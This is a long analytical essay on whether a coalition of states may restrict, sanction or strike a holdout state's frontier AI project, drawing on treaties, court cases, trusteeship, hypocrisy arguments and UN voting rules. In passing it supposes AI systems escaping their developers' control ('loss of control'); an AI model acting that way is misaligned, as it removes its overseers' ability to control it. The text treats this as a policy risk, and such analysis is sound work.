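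Under Article 4(8) of the protocol, the parties may continue trading with an outside state if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the controls and it has supplied data to show this. The restrictions are therefore aimed at what a state does about the chemicals, and a government that does not want to join can avoid them by complying as a member would. Outside states may attend the meeting as observers, but they cannot vote on whether they comply.

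The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers fish that swim between national waters and the high seas, treats outsiders in a similar way. Regional organisations set catch limits, and only states that join the organisation or agree to apply its limits may fish for the stocks it manages. But the organisation may not shut out a state with a "real interest" in the fishery, or set membership terms that discriminate against it, so a government that has to obey the limits can also help to set them. The agreement does not define a real interest, and existing members may have already divided up most of the catch by the time a newcomer joins.

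This arrangement is still consistent with Article 34, because it binds only states that have signed the 1995 agreement, even if they stay out of a regional organisation. A state that has joined neither has only its general duty, under the law of the sea, to cooperate in conserving fish. Members may close their ports to its boats, but they have no general right to board those boats on the high seas.

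A coalition on AI could borrow from both treaties. It could sell chips to any state that accepted its limits and let inspectors check, whether or not that state signed. It could also offer a seat to every state with a real interest. In fishing, those are roughly the states that catch the fish and the states whose waters the fish swim through. In AI, one could argue that they are all the states whose people would die in a catastrophe, including states with no AI laboratories. No law currently requires the coalition to offer those seats, whether or not it has a moral duty to do so.

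An organisation can close part of a shared fishery without entering any country, because the high seas belong to nobody. AI development is different because the holdout's data centre and laboratory are in its own territory. The coalition can restrict access to its own chips, markets and cloud services, but it has no similar right to close the holdout's facilities.

### When the danger is disputed and hard to see

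These rules work best when outsiders can observe what a state is doing. Australian scientists could measure fallout in rain and milk, customs officers can check a shipment of refrigerants, and a trawler is visible from the air. A training run is much harder to identify from abroad. A satellite may show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the computers inside are training a model or running a search engine. A state would need reasonable grounds, backed by documents, to demand notice from the holdout, and most of the relevant documents would be inside the holdout's laboratory.

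Finke reports that the fastest that a data centre for frontier AI has been built is about four months. If a non-member built one in secret, other states might still be collecting evidence when it opened. Since a finished system can be copied, a temporary suspension after training would achieve less than one before it.

One answer is to make the holdout prove that its project is safe. According to Druzin and colleagues, Judge Weeramantry defended this approach in 1995 because the state causing a danger usually holds the information about it. They would apply it to AI developers, who would have to understand the threat from their products before putting them on the market. But they concede that the approach lacks enough international support to count as law, citing the pulp mills judgment, in which the ICJ said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

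Druzin and colleagues also argue more broadly that every state already has a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They cite the precautionary principle, which they say has spread from environmental treaties to public health and has become a general principle of international law. They also cite the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. The UN's Human Rights Committee has said that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and in a case against Australia it considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The duty also extends to harm abroad that comes from a state's own territory. They conclude that a government must license and supervise dangerous AI work even without proof that a catastrophe is likely.

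The conclusion may be right, but existing law supports it less firmly than they suggest, as some of their own footnotes show. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Some lawyers think the principle applies only to the environment, and the Human Rights Committee endorsed it while discussing climate change and environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required much more evidence. In 1997 it rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear plant because they had not shown that the plant's new licence put them in specific, serious and imminent danger. People who feared a foreign AI project would have trouble meeting that test.

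Even if the duty exists, it would require the holdout's government to regulate its own laboratories. A government might satisfy it by licensing and inspecting them while letting the work continue. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the regulation should take. They argue for cooperation between states, but the holdout's duty would not give 120 other states the right to regulate its laboratories themselves.

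Precaution is more useful to the coalition as a defence of its own trade rules. If members barred the holdout's AI products from their markets, the holdout might complain to the World Trade Organization. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the organisation's appeal judges held that a government protecting health may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources, so the coalition would not need to show that most experts expected a catastrophe. It would still have to treat foreign and domestic products alike, so it could not ban a system from the holdout while allowing an equally dangerous one from a member. It would also need to explain why the product itself was dangerous, since a ban meant only to punish the laboratory would be harder to defend on health grounds.

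If the holdout broke a legal duty, for example by refusing all information and talks, injured states could take countermeasures. These are normally illegal acts, such as suspending a trade agreement, that the law permits in order to make the other state comply. They must be proportionate and may not involve force. The law is unsettled on whether states that have not been injured themselves may also take them. This matters for AI because every state might be in danger before any has been harmed. The International Law Commission left the question open in 2001, in its separate articles on state responsibility, and the ICJ did not settle it in 2025.

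A coalition that wanted to go further, say by disabling the data centre with a cyberattack, might plead necessity. This plea is valid only if breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary pleaded necessity after it abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that the environment was an essential interest but rejected the plea, partly because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. A plea based on a one in 1,000 risk from a system that does not exist yet would probably fail for the same reasons. The UN Charter would allow the coalition to bomb the laboratory only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack.

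## Whether a coalition may act for everyone at risk

Under international law, the coalition may protest, stop selling chips to the holdout and, within the trade rules, keep out the holdout's AI products. Whichever measure it chose, the coalition would probably say it was protecting the whole world. Step 4 of the reversed argument depends on a strong version of that claim, that 120 states may exercise a say that belongs to everyone, including many people who never asked them to.

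Suppose the coalition's members together have 5 billion people, the holdout has 50 million, and the 72 bystander states have the remaining 3.15 billion. Almost two in five of the people at risk then live under governments that have given the coalition no authority. They presumably want to survive, but they may still disagree with the coalition about what to do about the holdout. A bystander that shares a long border with the holdout might prefer a one in 1,000 risk of extinction to a much likelier war next door. Another might rely on the holdout for the only AI services it can afford.

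"Acting for everyone" can mean acting for their benefit or acting in their name. A lifeguard who pulls a stranger out of the sea acts for his benefit and doesn't need his authorization. A lawyer who settles a stranger's lawsuit acts in his name, and if he never hired her, the settlement doesn't bind him, however good its terms are. Stopping the holdout's project might well benefit everyone. But step 4 puts the coalition in the lawyer's position, because it would be using a share in the decision that belongs to other people.

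### States as trustees

A trustee manages property for someone who often had no part in choosing the trustee, such as a baby who inherits money from her grandmother. Trusteeship therefore seems a promising way to justify acting for people who never appointed anyone. The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti applied the idea to governments in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He compares a modern state to a family in a small flat in a crowded block of about two hundred households, whereas earlier states could behave more like the owners of secluded mansions.

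On Benvenisti's account, each government holds its territory partly in trust for humanity. It must consider foreigners' interests, give them a hearing and explain its decisions to them, though it need not treat them exactly as it treats its own citizens. It should also spare them harm, at least where its own people would lose nothing by it. A holdout that counted only the 0.6 percent of expected deaths within its borders would clearly fail this test.

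But each government's trust covers its own territory. States endangered by another state's AI development have a serious complaint, but Benvenisti's account doesn't give them authority to act inside that state's territory. It also requires the coalition's members to give the bystanders and the holdout's 50 million people a hearing and an explanation before adopting measures that will hurt them.

One could extend the account so that other states may step in when a trustee fails. In private law, a court can remove a bad trustee if the people he is supposed to serve complain. No court has that power over governments, and the closest historical precedent went badly. After the First World War, the League of Nations handed former German and Ottoman territories to other countries to govern as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received South West Africa (now Namibia), whose people had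 not chosen their trustee and could not dismiss it. South Africa imposed apartheid there, and in 1966 the International Court of Justice rejected a suit by Ethiopia and Liberia. The UN General Assembly declared the arrangement over later that year, but South Africa stayed until Namibia became independent in 1990.

The main objection to a self-appointed trustee is that it judges its own case. John Locke thought self-love would make people too partial to judge their own cases fairly. The coalition would decide how dangerous the holdout's project was, whether the coalition's own laboratories were just as dangerous, how to respond, and afterwards whether it had acted well.

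The holdout is no better placed to judge, since it is judging its own project. Somebody has to judge, and 120 governments will probably make fewer self-serving mistakes than one. This favors the coalition, but only if its members' interests differ. If all 120 expected to gain from shutting out a competitor, adding more members would do little to correct the bias.

English judges have dealt strictly with trustees who profit from their position. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford Market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and the profits, while admitting it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person who could not have it. By the same rule, a coalition that closed the holdout's project for everyone's safety could not let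 its own companies take over the business.

German law has a rule for people who look after someone else's affairs uninvited, such as a man who stops a leak in his neighbour's house. He must tell her as soon as he can and wait for her decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. He may go against her wishes if she would otherwise fail to perform in time a duty that matters to the public. Under this rule, the coalition could perhaps override the holdout's government if the project breaches a duty not to endanger others.

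The coalition would have more trouble claiming to act for the bystanders. The neighbour with the leak may be away on holiday, but all 72 bystander governments have ambassadors in New York, so the coalition could ask for their consent within a week. Forty might agree, and the coalition would then be acting for 160 states. Others might refuse, or agree to trade limits but not to military force. Only an emergency would excuse the coalition from asking.

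The holdout state's citizens are the most difficult case, because their government speaks for them and has refused. If the government is a dictatorship, its refusal is poor evidence of what they want, but so is the coalition's confidence that they would agree. They would also bear most of the harm from sanctions or a military strike. A trustee who protected everyone by placing nearly all the harm on one small group would need that group's consent or a very good reason.

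### When the coalition's members run the same risk

Suppose four of the coalition's 120 members have frontier AI laboratories and keep them running while the coalition demands that the holdout close its own. The holdout will reply that these members are doing what they condemn.

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen discusses two replies that can silence a critic without defending one's own conduct or denying that it was wrong. They are "you did it too" and "you helped to bring it about". The holdout might be able to use both, because companies in the coalition may have sold it the chips and trained the engineers its project depends on.

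Philosophers disagree about why hypocrisy should take away a critic's standing to complain. R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), argues that hypocrites shield themselves from the blame they direct at others, and so treat their own interests as more important than other people's. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller reach a similar view in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). They argue that the right to blame depends on moral equality, and that people forfeit that right if, without good reason, they are disposed to condemn faults in others that they excuse in themselves.

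On Fritz and Miller's view, criticism is hypocritical when the critic applies a double standard. A man who used to drive drunk can still criticise drunk drivers if he blames himself for having done it. Likewise, a member that had run dangerous AI projects for years could criticise the holdout after stopping them and admitting that they were wrong. The member could even keep a laboratory open without hypocrisy if it differed from the holdout's in a relevant way, such as having independent inspectors who could halt a training run. But the member would then have to accept the holdout's laboratory on the same terms.

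In *The Standing to Blame* (2013), Macalester Bell rejects the idea that hypocrites lose their standing, since their criticism can be accurate and may lead the person they criticise to change. If she is right, the holdout would still owe the coalition an answer, though the coalition would owe one too.

The right to reproach someone is different from the right to stop a danger. Suppose two drunk men leave a bar, each heading for his own car. It would be absurd for one to lecture the other about drunk driving, but his hypocrisy gives the other man no right to drive. If he throws the other man's keys into the river, pedestrians will be safer because there will be one drunk driver on the road instead of two.

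Similarly, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and its reactor was open to international inspectors, whereas Israel had never joined and probably already had nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and in the same resolution called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. Israel was in a poor position to criticise Iraq for wanting a bomb. It is disputed whether the raid made an Iraqi bomb less likely, because Iraq afterwards put more effort into a secret programme.

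Still, a coalition's hypocrisy can weaken its case for stopping the holdout as well as its right to complain. The drunk man could have made the road safer by staying off it himself. If all five laboratories are equally dangerous, the four members could remove most of the danger without coercing anyone by closing their own. Since force should be a last resort, a coalition should try halting its own work before using force against a holdout.

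A coalition's conduct at home is also evidence of its motives. A government that calls a 1 percent risk intolerable abroad but accepts the same risk at home either doesn't believe the figure or has another motive. It may then exaggerate the danger or keep the ban after the danger has passed. Once a state outside the agreement stops its development, the members' laboratories might slow down because they have one fewer rival, or they might take over that state's customers and engineers.

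The coalition's hypocrisy would not matter much if the holdout were about to start a training run with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Even if the only states able to stop the run were hypocrites, they should stop it, and then end their own runs. The charge of hypocrisy has more force when the risks are similar and there is time to deal with all of them.

The charge also doesn't apply to the 72 bystanders, which run no laboratories and so may reproach both the holdout and the four coalition members that do. The coalition's other 116 members have no laboratories either, but they would share the double standard if they condemned the holdout and excused the four. They could avoid this by supporting action against the holdout only if the four halt.

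### The MIRI draft

The charge of hypocrisy largely doesn't apply to the draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025, because the agreement would halt its own members' AI development too. The Article IV limit on the size of training runs applies to them, and several existing systems had already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. A government that wanted an advantage over its rivals would be unlikely to choose those terms.

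Members would keep some privileges. They could go on using the systems they had already built, 50 to 100 of which exceeded the limit by mid-2025. With the approval of the coalition's technical body, they could also do larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised their use. The drafters say they deny these chips to non-members for the safety of the members "and of all life on Earth". The rule treats bystanders the same as the holdout, so a bystander that wanted the chips only for its hospitals would still lose access to them because it had not joined. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, an outside state that follows the rules can keep trading.

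In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI says one reason to press even harmless countries to join is that the coalition must pay to monitor them. It proposes that the coalition offer new members access to shared computing power and help poorer ones with technical advice and costs. It also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, partly because providers there might undercut the coalition's own companies by skimping on safety. That is an ordinary commercial concern, and it exposes the coalition to the same temptation as the trustee of Romford Market, to benefit itself while acting for others.

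Scher and colleagues do provide for one outsider, Taiwan. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make membership difficult. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The coalition could offer the same terms to all 72 bystanders, which would make Article I much fairer to them.

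Under Article XII, any member may take "Protective Actions" against any state if there is credible evidence that the state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. Except in urgent cases, members should try sanctions and other milder measures first. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practicable, and it may not annex territory or use the operation to change the government.

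Article II makes the necessary evidence much easier to find. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it requires members to assume that any unauthorised project above the training limits aims to create one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. If the holdout used half as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, or about twice the limit, to train a system to help its tax office, every member would have to presume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

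The holdout would have little chance to rebut this presumption. The coalition's technical body supervises only members' projects, and only members may use the dispute procedure in Article XI. The holdout would also be breaching limits it had never accepted. The presumption makes some sense, since outsiders can't easily tell what a training run is for. It seems a reasonable ground for demanding an inspection, but a very poor one for an air strike.

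Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. They argue that superintelligence would threaten every member wherever it was built, so self-defence may require acting early. This would avoid step 4, because a state defending itself does not need anyone else's approval.

The Charter's right of self-defense covers armed attacks, and states that join the draft agreement cannot extend it among themselves, because duties under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. Members would promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, but the holdout and the 72 bystanders would not have made that promise.

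Self-defence is also an awkward basis for protecting other countries. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador and its neighbours. The International Court of Justice held that a state may use force in another's defence only if that state has declared itself under attack and asked for help. So even if a training run counted as an attack, the coalition could not bomb the holdout on behalf of bystander states until those states asked it to.

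An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its initial members are the United States and China. Others may join it later, though MIRI's *Summary* says those two may "perhaps ultimately" be its only members. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, and together they can amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, in writing, any member's training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If all 120 states in the example joined on these terms, two governments would be making these decisions for all the others.

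The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and can call for sanctions against a member that acted wrongly. But it decides by consensus, so if the United States had ordered the strike, it could apparently block a finding against itself, which is the problem with a self-appointed trustee. Barring the acting state from the vote would leave its chief rival as the only judge, which neither country would be likely to accept. A larger council would make such a rule much easier to accept. Article XII of the parallel text, published as *If Anyone Builds It*, also requires the council to report to a conference of all the members, which is an improvement but gives the other members no vote.

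Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, with its impartial review agreed in advance, is much stricter. Scher and colleagues' practical reply is that no treaty can stop a state from taking action it thinks necessary for its security, so it is better to write down when and how states may act. They think this would deter holdouts and make abuse less likely. They also regard American and Chinese participation as essential to any agreement, and a fairer treaty that neither country signed would protect nobody. These are good reasons to give both countries a lot of influence, but they don't explain why the other 191 states should regard the council as acting for them.

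The historical examples that Scher and colleagues give for Article XII are not very helpful either. They include the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But Iran had joined the NPT, and Iraq was under orders from the Security Council to disarm. India, Pakistan and Israel are closer to the holdout, since they never joined the treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons without any coalition bombing their laboratories.

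### Certified countries, democracies and trusted suppliers

An older proposal gives the coalition much less power, so it has much less to justify. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met common standards. Participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries inputs such as advanced chips. A government might have to enforce these limits to keep its own certificate, which would discourage it from making exceptions for friendly countries.

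This scheme hardly needs step 4, because each government would be controlling access to its own market and products, which it may do without acting on anyone else's behalf. The scheme also rests on shared risk, since a country's certificate depends on how it regulates AI. An outsider could obtain one by improving its rules, and the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lacked the staff. Trager and colleagues were willing to start with a small group but wanted countries without frontier AI to have seats on the organisation's board. The main gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a holdout would not need a certificate for a project run by its army.

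One of their models, the Financial Action Task Force, shows how well this kind of pressure can work. The task force is a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 uncooperative countries and territories, none of which was a member. By the end of 2006 the list was empty, and Russia, which had been on it, had joined the group. But in 2016 the task force's own reviewers found that the United States did not comply with its standard on identifying who owns companies, and it never blacklisted the United States. A small country that had changed its laws under threat of blacklisting could fairly complain of a double standard.

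Dario Amodei's proposal of June 2026 rests on mixed grounds. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent tests of powerful AI models before release. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that might speed up the other three. These rules would bind American companies, including his own. For the rest of the world, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan 2026) reports that Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their regulation, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, and that he hopes for worldwide membership in the longer term.

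His company, Anthropic, takes a similar position. It supports policies that help democracies keep a lead in advanced AI and make it harder for authoritarian governments to develop it. Its reason is that elected governments face checks on how they use the technology. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* compares his plan to Cold War politics. The comparison seems fair for the chip controls but less so for the testing rules.

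If a dictator would use powerful AI for conquest or repression, people in many countries have reason to want it in other hands. This reason applies only to misuse, because an AI system that escapes its developers is dangerous whoever built it. Suppose a project in a dictatorship carries a 1 percent risk of deliberate misuse and a 1 percent risk of loss of control. Moving it to a perfectly trustworthy democracy would remove the risk of misuse but not the risk of loss of control.

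A coalition of democracies therefore has the wrong membership for controlling some of the risks that concern Amodei. It might admit a democratic holdout with careless laboratories and exclude an undemocratic bystander with none. Ryan similarly objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, and that inspectors need access to wherever the danger is, which may well be outside the coalition. He also notes that the essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to share.

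The San Francisco Declaration is based more plainly on national advantage. The United States signed it on 15 November 2026 with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. In the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they say they are joined by a "shared interest in the sovereignty, security, and prosperity of our peoples", which does not include the peoples of other countries.

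The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, along with infrastructure such as ports and energy networks. According to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, a technology counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" could gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage from it, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. This definition protects a technology because a rival might get ahead by using it. The signatories could therefore share a dangerous system with a friendly country while keeping a harmless but profitable one from a hostile country. One of their five proposed working groups will deal with AI security and resilience, so they have not ignored danger altogether, but they are protecting the supply chain so that AI development can continue.

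Governments often put their own people first, but signatories that do so can't claim to act for everyone at risk. A selfish motive doesn't prove that withholding chips makes the world less safe, since doing so could still slow a reckless project. But it could also help the signatories' own laboratories move faster.

The next day, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to ideological divisions and exclusive groupings, Tseng reports. When Pax Silica began, the State Department had said that it was not trying to isolate any country, according to VOA (2026). But on the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, so Mao had some reason to see the declaration as part of a wider effort against China.

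Her phrase supports a claim to share in AI's benefits more than a claim to limit its dangers. If AI belongs to humanity, people outside China also have an interest in what Chinese laboratories do with it, but Mao offered them no control over that. China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026, and it has grown to 37 members, most of them developing countries, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. The editorial describes Pax Silica as a non-binding initiative with 26 members and says Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Together they include at most 62 of the UN's 193 members, so at least 131 governments have authorised neither Washington's group nor Beijing's to act for them.

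## Whether every state must have a seat

A coalition that cannot speak for other states could give them a seat and let them speak for themselves. The all-affected principle seems to require this. The holdout's AI work puts people in every other country at risk, and the holdout's own people would lose an industry if it stopped, so both groups should have a say in whether it continues. A coalition that cites the principle to claim a part in that decision cannot consistently exclude the holdout.

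The 72 bystanders belong there too, because they bear the risk of the project and may lose access to chips under a ban.

The all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those whom a decision binds, leads to much the same result once the coalition starts enforcing its limits. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini discusses a version that covers anyone whom a decision coerces in practice, even if no law formally binds them. Sanctions on the holdout would count as coercion. A chip embargo on the bystanders is less clear, because the political theorist David Miller distinguishes coercing people from preventing them from doing something. On his view, a closed border stops a traveller from entering but doesn't force her to do anything, and one could say the same of an embargo. Valentini replies that one could describe most laws that way. A tax, for example, prevents people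 from keeping all their income, but it still needs democratic approval.

Ryan wants broad participation in AI governance for more practical reasons. He thinks a closed coalition would have trouble inspecting outsiders, and that it would lack legitimacy because governments cooperate more readily with rules they helped to write. He proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. Negotiators would borrow from arms control, which has long had to work between rivals, and the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with wider backing than any one coalition would have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and to restrict them where necessary.

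The nuclear institutions Ryan cites as a precedent offer less support for equal seats. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency were, as he says, meant for rivals as well as friends. But the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, and a board of 35 governments decides whether the agency reports a country to the Security Council. A country can therefore belong to both and have very little control. Ryan also recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiations, and he concludes that work on verification should begin early. The episode also suggests that a powerful country can use its seat in negotiations for years and then reject the result.

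### What governments asked for at the UN

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many governments wanted to help write the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closest to the all-affected principle when she said that AI will affect every state, so it "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes her and the president of Türkiye, who called for a UN convention on AI. At a Security Council meeting the same week, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms"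 that they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies should not use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. Pakistan's ambassador similarly told the Security Council on 24 November that security measures should not become tools for blocking other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*.

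Dar's distinction between pacing and gatekeeping gives a fairly simple test for the coalition. It is pacing if nobody may train a system above a certain size. It is gatekeeping if four members may carry on while everyone else has to stop, or if a hospital outside the coalition cannot buy chips that a hospital inside it can. A coalition could fail the test even if it sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

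Some countries argued for a seat on grounds other than danger. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both mentioned their minerals, which the AI industry needs. These minerals are a reason to expect other countries to bargain with them, but under the all-affected principle a country without such minerals has the same claim to be heard.

A state can also demand a seat without wanting limits. Nigeria's vice president told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI preemptively. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models, a position a holdout could endorse. All three would have seats in an inclusive body and might well vote with the holdout.

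### Whether the world has a public that could vote

Critics of worldwide democracy often say that it needs a demos, a people who can govern themselves together, and that no such people exists at the world level. Valentini shows that this objection can mean several things.

It might mean that no decision concerns everyone, so there is no group of people who all ought to take part. She thinks this is plainly false of climate change and international finance, and it would be just as false of an AI project that might kill everyone.

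The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks that equal votes are fair only among people who have roughly equal stakes in their common decisions over time. People in the Maldives have far more at stake in climate policy than people in Britain, so giving both the same vote would be unfair. Valentini answers, following Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, that people's say should then be proportional to their stakes. Somebody would have to measure those stakes. Valentini accepts that people will often disagree about them, but argues that nobody can reasonably deny that Bangladesh has more to lose from climate change than Britain has.

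Extinction fits Christiano's condition of equal stakes better than climate change does, because everyone has one life to lose. But preventing it would burden states unequally. The holdout would give up its project, while a country with no laboratories might lose almost nothing. Christiano is also concerned with a whole range of decisions, so equal stakes in one would probably not satisfy him.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that a world democracy would not work. Voters have to trust each other to some extent and agree on basic matters such as individual rights, or the losers won't accept the result. Valentini concedes that the world does not meet this condition today. She imagines a democratic climate organisation that votes to hold polluters responsible, which would require the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She expects that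 the United States would refuse. It would probably also refuse to comply with a vote to close American AI laboratories.

She denies that this makes world democracy hopeless. Citizens of large countries don't feel much solidarity with most of their compatriots either, and an unemployed Spaniard may have more sympathy for an unemployed American than for a rich Spanish banker. Members of the European Parliament have often voted with their party rather than their country. She also cites Daniel Deudney, who argues that communities able to do each other great violence have repeatedly united under a common government. Fear of AI might have the same effect, but it might equally produce rival alliances.

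Valentini does not think everything must wait until then. She would have international law forbid actions that foreseeably deprive people of their most basic rights, without putting those rights to a vote, and would use democratic procedures for questions on which people reasonably disagree. If the holdout's project had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, it would surely be among the forbidden actions. If the chance were one in 1,000, and experts disputed even that figure, people would reasonably disagree about whether the project violates anyone's rights, and some institution would have to settle the question.

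### Whether a government's seat includes its people

An inclusive body would seat governments, but the all-affected principle is about people. With one vote per state, India's 1.4 billion people would have the same voting power as Tuvalu's 10,000. Even if all 193 states had equal populations, 97 of them could win a vote. If each of those 97 governments had the support of just over half its citizens, the winning side would represent only about a quarter of the world's people.

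One could weight votes by population instead. India and China would then have more than a third of the votes between them, and the holdout would have 0.6 percent. Small states would probably not join on those terms.

Dictatorships are a harder problem, because excluding them from the body would also exclude the people who live under them, who face the same danger as everyone else and had no part in choosing their rulers. It might also exclude some of the laboratories. So it seems better to admit dictatorships, without pretending that a dictator's vote shows what his people want.

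The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, partly addresses this by giving each country four delegates. Two represent the government, one employers and one workers, and each may vote independently. An AI body could reserve seats for scientists or for members of the parliamentary opposition. This would help people in fairly free countries, but a dictatorship would presumably pick all of its country's delegates.

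### What a seat is worth without a voting rule

Open membership does not settle how much say each state will have, as China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization shows. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, written in June 2026, a month before 29 countries signed the founding agreement, Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared the organization's design with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. They found that it was to be open to any sovereign state, without a test of political values, but that who would pay and who would decide were still undefined, so a government could not have known from the invitation whether its vote would ever matter.

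Suppose all 193 states have a seat and vote on whether to stop the holdout's project. The coalition's 120 members vote in favour and everyone else votes against.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 120 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all states | 129 | Fails by 9 |
| Unanimity | 193 | Fails by 73 |

Under a simple majority, the holdout would face the same ban that the coalition would have imposed without it. The seat still has some value, because the holdout could argue its case and propose changes, and it would need to win over only 24 coalition members to defeat the ban. Including every state also raises the number of governments needed to order the shutdown from 61 to 97.

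Under a two-thirds rule, the coalition would need support from nine bystanders, so it would have a reason to listen to them. A unanimity rule would give the holdout a veto, so the project would continue however dangerous it was.

Abstentions can change the result. In the UN General Assembly, important questions need a two-thirds majority of the states that vote yes or no. If 13 bystanders abstained, 180 states would be voting, and the coalition's 120 would be exactly enough.

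The wording of the question can matter just as much, because whoever chooses what happens when neither side has enough votes can practically decide the case. If stopping the project takes 129 votes, any 65 states can protect it, but if all frontier AI work requires permission and permission takes 129 votes, any 65 states can block it. With 120 states against the project and 73 for it, neither side has 129, so the project continues under the first rule and stops under the second.

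A body could also require separate majorities from different groups of states. Under the Montreal Protocol, tighter controls on chemicals already covered by the treaty can pass with two-thirds of the vote, but that must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it. An AI body could require a majority of states with frontier laboratories and a majority of those without. That would stop either group from imposing limits on the other, but if only five states had frontier laboratories, three of them could block any limit.

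No existing body gives every state a seat and can also bind them. The UN Security Council can bind states but has only 15 seats, while the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, can mostly only make recommendations.

### When one state is enough

Another argument for deciding together does not depend on fairness. Suppose five states could each build an AI system that would endanger everybody if even one of them built it. Each state studies the evidence honestly but has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the system is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them builds it.

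Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, gave this problem its name. If *N* agents can each act alone and each has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

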